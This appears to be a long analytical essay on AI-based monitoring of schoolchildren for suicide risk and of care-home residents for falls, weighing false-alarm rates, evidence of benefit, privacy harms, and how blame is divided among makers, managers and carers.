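The quality of the human review also matters. Gaggle says trained safety professionals check its alerts, but a lawsuit by pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that outside contractors do this, according to the AI Incident Database. Cai (2026), in *Beyond the Classroom*, reports criticism that the company expects reviewers to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, a reviewer would have an average of 18 seconds to assess each one, including whether a pupil's writing about suicide is fiction.

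The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes one alert in Neosho, Missouri. A 16-year-old girl used her school laptop at night to text a friend that she planned to overdose. The software alerted the school district's head counsellor, who contacted the police. An officer woke the girl's mother, who had not known about the monitoring. When they reached the girl's bedroom, she had already overdosed, and they rushed her to hospital.

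This alert may well have saved her life, but only because the counsellor responded before dawn and an officer was free to go to the house. The same article describes a family in Connecticut who missed a phone call around midnight and found three officers at the door 15 minutes later. A poem their 17-year-old daughter had written years earlier had triggered the alert. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life".

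### The Lawrence and Vancouver records

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from public records that journalists requested. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the Lawrence district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 caused by homework. Gaggle also flagged photography pupils' work for nudity and deleted it from their accounts, but copies on the pupils' own devices showed the flags were mistaken. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

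In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for violent threats, according to The Hechinger Report. Many of the alerts were serious, but others were false alarms, such as one about an essay on consent. Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, where pupils presumably do more creative writing, it flagged about a quarter of them.

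District officials accidentally gave the journalists links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, which anyone with the links could read without a password. Gaggle has since restricted access, but it still leaves links open for the first 72 hours so that emergency contacts can quickly open a late-night alert on their phones.

### Why the share of non-issues isn't enough

Officials thought almost two-thirds of the Lawrence alerts were non-issues and more than 400 deserved attention. That is a high positive predictive value for a system that flags rare events. But Gaggle also flags drugs, bullying and nudity, so the number of alerts involving a pupil in danger of suicide would have been far lower.

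Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If 36 of the 1,200 alerts were this urgent, and staff spent 15 minutes on each of the nearly 800 non-issues, the district would have spent about 200 hours on false alarms, or five and a half hours for each urgent warning. Many schools would happily accept that, but they might feel differently if each false alarm meant police officers waking a child.

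The officials' judgements could also be wrong. A suicidal pupil may tell the head teacher that the writing was only a joke, and the alert is then counted as a non-issue. On the other hand, staff may already have known about some of the pupils whose alerts were real. The records also leave out pupils in danger whom the software missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity.

Alert numbers also can't be compared directly between districts. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. In Vancouver, one pupil in ten had an alert in a single year. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the software's settings and in which alerts each district counted.

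At the other extreme is New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 pupils that uses a free version of a program called Bark. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that Bark has produced hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, or at least 500 per pupil. Nobody can investigate that many, and receiving so many can cause alarm fatigue. An administrator there gives priority to pupils who set off alerts repeatedly, but a pupil in danger may set off only one.

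### Companies' claims of lives saved

Gaggle says on its website that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. Stateline explains that such figures count alerts suggesting that a pupil may be about to harm themselves or others. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that has criticised the industry, objects that nobody can know what would have happened without the alert.

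Gaggle's figure amounts to roughly 1,000 lives saved a year, which must be inflated. In 2021 about 11 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide. At that rate, six million people would have about 660 suicides a year, and six million schoolchildren would have fewer, because young adults have a higher rate. Even if no pupil monitored by Gaggle died by suicide, similar pupils without it would have to die by suicide at one and a half times the national rate for the claim to be true.

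In a survey of school staff quoted in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, users reported that safety platforms had helped to prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. This figure is even less believable, since it equals 250 per 100,000 pupils a year, more than 20 times the national suicide rate.

GoGuardian (2025) makes the more modest claim that Beacon has kept an estimated 18,623 pupils from coming to physical harm since March 2020. This estimate also depends on the number of alerts sent. Some urgent alerts surely did lead to rescues, but it is a mistake to count every urgent alert as a rescue.

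### What school staff told RAND

The research organisation RAND interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*. K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health care providers described pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have detected.

This is good evidence that staff sometimes learn something new from the software. Tracy Clements, then a counsellor in Neosho, gave The Pitch a plausible reason. She said Beacon identified successful, sociable pupils who could hide their distress from adults, because "kids are more honest with Google". She had doubted the software until she drove to a pupil's home after an alert about the pupil's search and found signs of preparations for an overdose.

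But interviews can't establish how often this happens, because staff remember the pupils they reached in time and may never learn about those the software missed. The RAND researchers wrote in Time in 2024 that no study had checked how many flagged pupils were really at risk or how many at-risk pupils the software missed, and that nobody had documented whether flagged pupils received treatment. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that there was too little data to know how well the tools identify pupils at risk.

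Some studies with promising titles don't fill this gap. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied 227 young people whose schools used Bark. It found that cyberbullying and other online risk factors were associated with later suicide-related behaviour, but it measured that behaviour by whether Bark had issued a severe alert, so the result can't be used to check whether the alerts are right. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* (Adrian, Coifman and colleagues, 2020) examined a prototype that scanned high school pupils' social media. Pupils and staff saw advantages in it, but concerns about private messages made them less enthusiastic.

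### The one study that counts suicides

Only one study seems to have compared suicide rates with and without this kind of software. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compared 65 US counties that had sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

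The similar starting rates make this better than a simple comparison of users and non-users. But districts that pay for Beacon and keep using it may also have hired counsellors or trained teachers to recognise distress, which could have produced the same difference. Choosing counties with sustained use also leaves out any that stopped using Beacon, perhaps because they lacked the staff to respond.

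The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The study counted suicides across whole counties, including those of young people whose schools didn't use Beacon. If half of a county's young people were in schools with Beacon, the software would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among those pupils to reduce the county's rate by 26%, which would be an extraordinary result for any suicide prevention programme.

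The preprint says that causal inferences are limited, and GoGuardian (2025) acknowledged this when it publicised the study. The company's announcement refers to the researchers as if they were independent, but its footnote begins "We analyzed". GoGuardian staff may have taken part, or somebody may just have copied the abstract's wording.

Local success stories are even weaker evidence. Neosho averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, and later reported four years with none. Two a year is very high for a small district, so the number would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. Clements also credits earlier work across the town to teach pupils coping skills and tell them where to get help.

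National changes may have contributed to the county study's results in its later years. Fortune (2026) reports that suicides among Americans aged 15 to 23 were 11% below the expected number between July 2022, when a national crisis line opened, and December 2024. The crisis line can't explain much of the county result, since it opened late in the county study and served the control counties too.

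A randomised trial would be large but possible. If ten pupils in 100,000 died by suicide each year, researchers would need about 2.2 million pupils in each group for a year to reliably detect a 25% reduction, and more if they randomised whole districts. The companies already monitor enough pupils for this. Hospital treatment for self-harm is much more common than suicide, so a trial that measured it instead could be far smaller. No study of how monitoring affects self-harm or the treatment pupils receive seems to have appeared by early December 2026. RAND recommended that districts at least track what happens to pupils after an alert, which would cost little.

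### Police, arrests and forced hospital stays

The RAND researchers found that many schools send suicide alerts directly to the police because they have nobody to read them at weekends and during holidays. An officer can get to a house quickly at any hour and call an ambulance, which is what the girl in Neosho needed. But police officers have less training than counsellors in talking to distressed teenagers, and the researchers warn that such encounters can turn violent, especially for pupils of colour.

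In Polk County, the nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic. Hospitalisation may have saved the lives of some of the 72, but the total alone doesn't show how many it helped rather than only frightened.

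The same software also looks for threats to other people, and a careless joke can set it off. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat. She was replying to friends who had been teasing her about her complexion. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl, and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

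Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the system as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law leaves staff little discretion, so a false alarm can have much worse consequences.

### Exposed secrets and pupils who stop writing

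Like the cameras on psychiatric wards, this software raises problems of privacy and consent, but pupils' writing can reveal things that a camera can't. At least six pupils in the Vancouver documents had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

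In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, 18% of LGBTQ+ pupils said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. One well-known case in a school could account for many of those answers, so the share of pupils the software outed is probably much lower.

Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023, according to *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025). This should prevent alerts about sexuality alone, but it wouldn't have helped the pupil in Durham, whose alert was about self-harm. A pupil who is suicidal because of rejection at home will often write about both in the same document, and telling the parents could then increase the danger.

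Pupils who know about the software can also avoid it. A Vancouver counsellor called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm" but said that pupils find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. In Oklahoma, a girl who learned that her school used Gaggle stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her periods. If a pupil stops looking for help with suicidal thoughts, the school loses a warning and the pupil may lose the help. A drop in alerts could mean that pupils are safer or that they are hiding their distress.

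Some pupils use the monitoring to ask for help. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who knew that a member of staff read the alerts from Gaggle, the monitoring software, and used it to ask for help. This depends on pupils trusting the adult who reads the message. In Durham, a teacher promised pupils that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, not knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software passed on what one pupil wrote, which gave the pupils less reason for trust.

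### When there are too few counsellors

Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told the newspapers that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". In Lawrence, nearly 190 alerts arrived in the first weeks, many outside school hours. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the superintendent apologised to staff, who had too little training and were overwhelmed.

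Vancouver agreed to pay $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of employing one more counsellor. The price is low mainly because it doesn't include the people who respond to alerts. One counsellor could not read everything that some 22,000 pupils write, and meeting each of the 2,200 pupils who had an alert in a year, for about half an hour each, would leave the counsellor no time for anyone else.

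Finding treatment for a pupil can be harder than responding to the alert. The Vancouver counsellor handled only three or four alerts a month, but Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri, told The Pitch that rural areas often don't have enough mental health providers to take the pupils that schools refer. An alert can still help there, since an adult can remove a means of suicide or stay with the pupil overnight, but the pupil may then wait a long time for treatment.

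Schools also fail to act on problems they already know about. Owasso, the Oklahoma district that monitored the girl who stopped searching, received 281 alerts for suicide and 168 for harassment in the 2023–24 school year. That year a nonbinary teenager at its high school died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had responded to some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference", a problem that better detection would not have solved.

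### Alerts from chatbots

Teenagers also confide in AI chatbots, and the Vancouver files included role-play sessions with chatbots. Beacon now scans pupils' conversations with AI, and some chatbots have their own alerts.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that uses machine learning to look for signs of self-harm, abuse and violence. When it detects a possible risk, it asks the pupil whether it understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives them a crisis line to call, helps them make a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. Asking first should prevent many false alarms, but a suicidal pupil who denies the risk could go unnoticed for up to a day. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so it is weak evidence that the alerts help.

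Other chatbot companies alert parents instead. OpenAI introduced this in September 2025 for parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the software detects signs of acute distress, trained reviewers look at the case and decide whether to contact the parents. A parent is more likely than a school counsellor to be in the house at night, but a New Franklin administrator warned that "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue". A teenager can also avoid the alerts by using an unlinked account. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have reported whether alerts to parents reduce self-harm or get teenagers into treatment sooner.

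## Who is responsible when a machine shares the watch

An alert about a teenager may pass through software, a reviewer, a school official and a police officer before it reaches a parent. If help comes too late, each person involved can blame someone else. The same thing can happen in a care home, though fewer people handle the alert.

### An unanswered alert

Suppose a care home has 40 residents and two care workers on the night shift, Anna and Joe. At 2.10 a.m. a ceiling sensor detects that Mrs Hall, who is 90, has fallen in her bedroom, and it sends an alert to both workers' phones. Anna is holding up a man in a bathroom, and he would fall if she left. Joe, who is upstairs, sees the alert but assumes Anna will go because Mrs Hall's room is on her corridor. They find Mrs Hall 90 minutes later with a broken hip and pressure injuries from lying on the floor.

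The maker set the detection threshold low so that the sensor would miss few falls. As a result, the home gets about 30 alerts a night, nearly all of them false. The manager bought the system and decided how many staff work at night.

| | Controlled | Knew | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The threshold and how alerts are sent | How often its sensors give false alerts | The threshold, or what happens when nobody answers |
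| Manager | Staffing, purchasing and the home's rules | That both workers are often busy at once | The number of staff, or who must answer each alert |
| Anna | Which resident to help | That an alert had arrived, but not whether it was real | Almost nothing without dropping the man |
| Joe | Whether to go | That an alert had arrived, but not what Anna was doing | He could have gone, or phoned Anna |

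The slow response caused Mrs Hall's pressure injuries, but not her broken hip. Joe made the most obvious mistake that night, but the manager had months to prevent it and more ways to do so.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently understand and control. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what it will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible.

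Matthias thought that machines that keep learning while in use would break this arrangement. He imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The programmers didn't write the rule that caused the delay and could not have predicted it. They also could not have removed every such error, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be held responsible for them.

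Mrs Hall's sensor worked, and people made all the decisions that left her on the floor, so her case doesn't fall into this gap. Many real monitors use fixed thresholds, which makes them ordinary machines in Matthias's sense. His argument applies better to something like the Lancashire lamps, whose software adjusted to each room during its first weeks. If that adjustment caused a lamp to miss a fall, the engineers might truthfully say they could not have foreseen it.

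But they could have estimated how many falls the lamps would miss, even if they couldn't say which ones. Matthias considered this reply in a footnote and rejected it, because a statistic about lifts doesn't guarantee against a particular error. That standard seems too demanding. A hospital can't predict which patient will fall tonight either, and it still has to answer for its staffing and precautions. A maker that knows its product misses one fall in 20 can tell its customers, and a home that knows this can keep its night rounds.

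Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls it a "mirage". On this view, software can't bear responsibility, so none can pass to it, and designers, deployers and operators each keep their own duties. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists", and those who think the gap can't be resolved "fatalists". Matthias himself noted that society already accepts some accidents as nobody's fault and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

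The deflationists are mostly right about monitoring in hospitals and care homes, because an identifiable organisation nearly always chose the machine and decided who would respond to it. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, and compensation closes only some of them. They ask who deserves blame, whether anyone can explain a failure to the people it affected, whether anyone can explain it to the public, and whether anyone is working to prevent the next one. A court could order a care home to pay Mrs Hall's family while nobody could tell them why a neural network had missed an earlier fall. Matthias has also shifted his emphasis towards institutions, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

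### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to blame the person nearest the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation.

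One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

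Elish also discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If something goes wrong in the handover, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, a fall detector has done everything its maker promised once it has sent the alert, so if nobody comes, the failure appears to be Anna's.

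People don't always blame the human operator after an accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had already spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. If she is right, carers are safer from unfair blame when a monitor misses an event than when it sends an alert they can't answer, because the alert proves that somebody could have known.

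Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. She was also writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Two recent sets of experiments give some idea of how people divide blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. Just over a third assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that software can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the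 AI, depending on the method of calculation.

None of these cases involved a carer, and jurors may sympathise more with a care worker than with someone who typed a careless prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which should help Anna and Joe. But the same jurors were suspicious of injured people, so a care home's lawyer might argue that Mrs Hall should have rung her bell before getting up.

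*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people still held developers causally responsible when an AI played a leading part in the harm. Participants also blamed the human user less when a developer was added to the story. An investigation that examines only the night shift may therefore make the carers seem more at fault than one that also examines the manager and the machine's developer.

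### When each person expects another to act

Joe wrongly assumed that somebody else was already on the way. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the classic experiment, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other participants, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people could too.

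Of the students who thought they were alone, 85% reported the seizure before the recording cut out. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

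A larger group also contains more people who might help. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one person acts as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of acting and n is the number of people. From their percentages, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure works out to 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. But the larger group was slower. After 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having been helped, compared with zero for a victim with five. That delay matters more for a swimmer underwater than for Mrs Hall, who could have waited another minute without much harm.

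The students were strangers with no duty to one another, and there were only 13 in each of the smallest and largest groups. Carers have duties and training, which should make them quicker to act. But like the students, a care worker who gets a phone alert sent to several people can't see what the others are doing.

Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a hospital nurse who silenced a heart monitor's alarm in the patient's room and relied on a technician to pass on warnings from a central screen. The technician had other duties besides watching the monitors. Each could reasonably have thought that the other was paying attention.

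A fairly simple remedy is for the system to send each alert to one named person first and pass it on if that person doesn't accept it within a set time. The monitors in Khanna and colleagues' trial worked in much the same way. In Mrs Hall's case, Joe would have received the alert when Anna failed to answer, and he would have known he was responsible for it.

### Who has to do what

Makers of monitoring systems usually describe them as assistive. Lynxight sells a camera system for swimming pools. In *Will AI Make Lifeguards Stop Watching the Water?*, published on its website, the company calls the product a decision support system and says accountability for supervision "does not transfer to software". It describes complacency as a matter of how pools design their supervision, and advises them to decide in advance who acknowledges an alert, who enters the water and who covers the zone left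 empty.

That is good advice and would prevent the kind of mistake Joe made. But Lynxight also reports that one of its customers expects to reduce staffing by up to 20% in some locations. The company says this doesn't replace lifeguards, and a pool can sensibly put fewer on duty when it has fewer swimmers. Still, a pool that cuts staff because of the cameras is relying on the software for some of its supervision, whatever Lynxight says on its website about accountability.

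Saadeh and colleagues call this kind of change "decision substitution". They argue that a vendor may sell a tool as support while busy clinicians use it in place of their own judgement, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the decision. This is a bigger problem for software that predicts deterioration from hundreds of measurements than for a fall detector. Anyone can check a fall alarm by looking into the bedroom, but a nurse may have no practical way to check such a prediction.

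Hospitals' own procedures are more specific. The *Oxehealth Procedure* (2024) of TEWV, an NHS mental health trust in north-east England, covers Oxevision bedroom cameras. Staff must decide how to respond to an orange warning based on the patient's risk, and must go to the room immediately if there is a red alert. If the camera can't find a breathing rate in two attempts, someone must check the patient in person. Only a registered nurse may switch a room's camera on or off, and the ward team must confirm the status of every room at each handover.

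According to the procedure, the system sends no automatic alert when a patient's pulse or breathing changes or, in ordinary bedrooms, when a patient stops moving. The alerts and their thresholds differ between wards, so agency staff who work on several wards need to check which alerts are active.

According to TEWV, staff "remain responsible for the patient" and must always use their clinical judgement. That is hard to disagree with as a statement about care, but it also means that a nurse can be responsible for answering an alert when the ward has nobody free to send.

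Suppose Anna and Joe each spend 40% of the night on tasks they can't safely leave. If those tasks come at random times, both workers are busy 16% of the time, so about five of the home's 30 nightly alerts arrive when nobody can respond. A third worker would reduce that to about two. The real numbers could be higher, because lifting a resident often takes two people. Training and discipline can't remove these delays, and neither Anna nor Joe has the authority to hire anyone or change the sensor's threshold.

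### Negligence and the institutions

The law has a simpler starting point than philosophy because software can't be a defendant. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an American negligence claim generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual cause, a close enough connection to the injury, and damage. Anna probably breached no duty, since a reasonable carer would not drop one resident to reach another, but Joe may have breached his. In countries whose law follows the English tradition, an employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the family would normally sue the home.

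The home can also be liable for its own decisions. *Family Sues After Patient Dies Behind Privacy Curtain*, an article for nurses, describes a lawsuit over a patient's death in which the court refused to drop the corporate defendants. Someone at the corporate level, rather than a doctor or nurse, had decided not to use bed alarms. The nurses also had to defend themselves over their failure to monitor the patient.

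*Falls* (2013), from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, reports a case in which an 86-year-old patient at high risk of falling was injured in a fall from a bed whose alarm nobody had switched on. A New Jersey appeal court found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether the hospital had breached its duty of care, but the ruling did not establish that anyone was liable.

The New Jersey case may help explain why hospitals are reluctant to give up bed alarms. Randomised trials have not shown that the alarms prevent falls, but once an alarm is part of a hospital's protocol, leaving it off looks like a lapse.

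American regulators have penalised nursing homes for failures that involved both people and alarms. In January 2026 a judge at the US health department upheld a $12,605 penalty against Crenshaw Nursing Home in Los Angeles. A resident with schizophrenia, whom staff had assessed as likely to leave, walked out one evening through a patio door with a broken alarm. Staff were supposed to record her location every hour but made no entries from 3 p.m. to midnight. A charge nurse noticed at about 11 p.m. that she wasn't in bed and looked for her, but took no further action. The home reported her missing the next morning, and she returned two days after that.

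The home paid the penalty, which supports the view that institutions remain answerable. But two nurses lost their jobs and the charge nurse was suspended for two days. Some of the staff had clearly made mistakes. Nurses assigned to the resident also told the inspector they didn't know she had a plan to stop her leaving, and the team meeting the plan required had never taken place.

In an earlier case before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, *Central Park Rehabilitation and Nursing Center* (2018), a nurse in Syracuse, New York, thought that a confused new resident needed a bracelet that works with an alarm system, but the home had none in stock. Two weeks later, the day before the delivery arrived, a staff member mistook the woman for a visitor and showed her to the front door. Police found her wandering downtown, unhurt. The judge upheld penalties totalling $18,000 against the home.

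Judgments about carers who silenced alarms are harder to find. ECRI's *Telemetry* (2014) describes testimony from a hearing about unemployment benefits. A hospital had fired a nurse who had turned off the alarms for a patient who later died. The nurse said the alarms "were always going off, even if the patients weren't in distress". He was already on a final warning for other disciplinary matters.

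Turning off the alarms was a serious breach, but his explanation also describes alarm fatigue, and an investigator should ask who was responsible for the settings. Hindsight can make a nurse's doubts look more foolish than they were. In another hospital case, described by AHRQ PSNet, a monitor repeatedly warned overnight that a patient's heart had stopped. The nurse checked several times and found him well each time.

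### Product liability and the EU AI Act

A maker can be liable for a defective product, and defects can include an unsafe design or a failure to warn about known risks. Mrs Hall's family could argue that a sensor is badly designed if it gives 30 alerts a night, most of them false, or that it should repeat unanswered alerts. The maker would reply that the sensor detected the fall and the home ignored the alert. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

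How a court divides the fault can matter as much as who is at fault. Suppose an American jury values Mrs Hall's injuries at $100,000 and assigns 85% of the fault to the home, 10% to the maker and 5% to Mrs Hall for not ringing her bell. Under the rules that Nguyen and colleagues call comparative negligence and proportionate liability, the home owes $85,000 and the maker $10,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $95,000 from the maker, which would help if the home had gone bankrupt. But under contributory negligence, even her 5% share of the fault would leave her with nothing.

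Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions makes developers and deployers liable in proportion to their fault, but only in discrimination cases, so it would not cover a fall.

The EU AI Act addresses some of the problems Anna and Joe faced. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who gave a care worker responsibility for alerts but no power to act on them would have trouble meeting that standard.

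These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A simple fall sensor may not count as high-risk, and one that uses only a fixed threshold may not count as AI.

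### Alerts as evidence

Monitors also create records that investigators can use. Lynxight's system stores images and response times. TEWV allows staff to request clear video from a patient's bedroom after an incident causes serious harm or death, or after a safeguarding allegation. In both the Los Angeles and Syracuse cases, video helped establish how the resident had left. The blank hourly log in Los Angeles also became evidence against the home.

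Such records can implicate managers as well as carers. If Mrs Hall's home had received monthly reports of slow responses at night and done nothing, those reports would help her family show that the home knew about the danger. Records can also clear someone, for example if footage shows that a nurse arrived within a minute when a relative remembers a longer wait.

But a log usually records only the alert, not the rest of the shift. In this case it would show that Anna's phone received a message at 2.10 and that nobody reached the room until 3.40. It wouldn't mention the man in the bathroom, where there was no sensor.

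Nurses are aware of how these records may make them look. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, interviewed 15 nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. One became more afraid of being blamed when doctors stood beside her, staring at the monitor and urging her to adjust the drugs. A senior nurse said, "Responsibility is huge, but power is limited". Another nurse worried that doctors would take unstable readings as a sign of poor nursing.

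The interviews come from one intensive care unit, and nurses with strong feelings may have been more willing to take part. The nurses didn't discuss AI, but they work beside monitors every day, and their complaint is very close to Elish's idea of a person who takes the blame without having control.

Fear of blame can also change how carers work. One nurse in Hangzhou said she did everything "to be beyond reproach". Such fear may make carers more careful, but it could also lead them to answer the alerts that leave a record before the needs that don't. Lynxight warns its customers that using the records to punish staff discourages reporting, and a home that did so would learn less about why its alerts go unanswered. Wang and colleagues recommend stating explicitly who across the whole team reviews, adjusts and responds to alarms. An investigator who wants to know why Mrs Hall waited 90 minutes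 would need that list of duties, the staff rota and the alert log.
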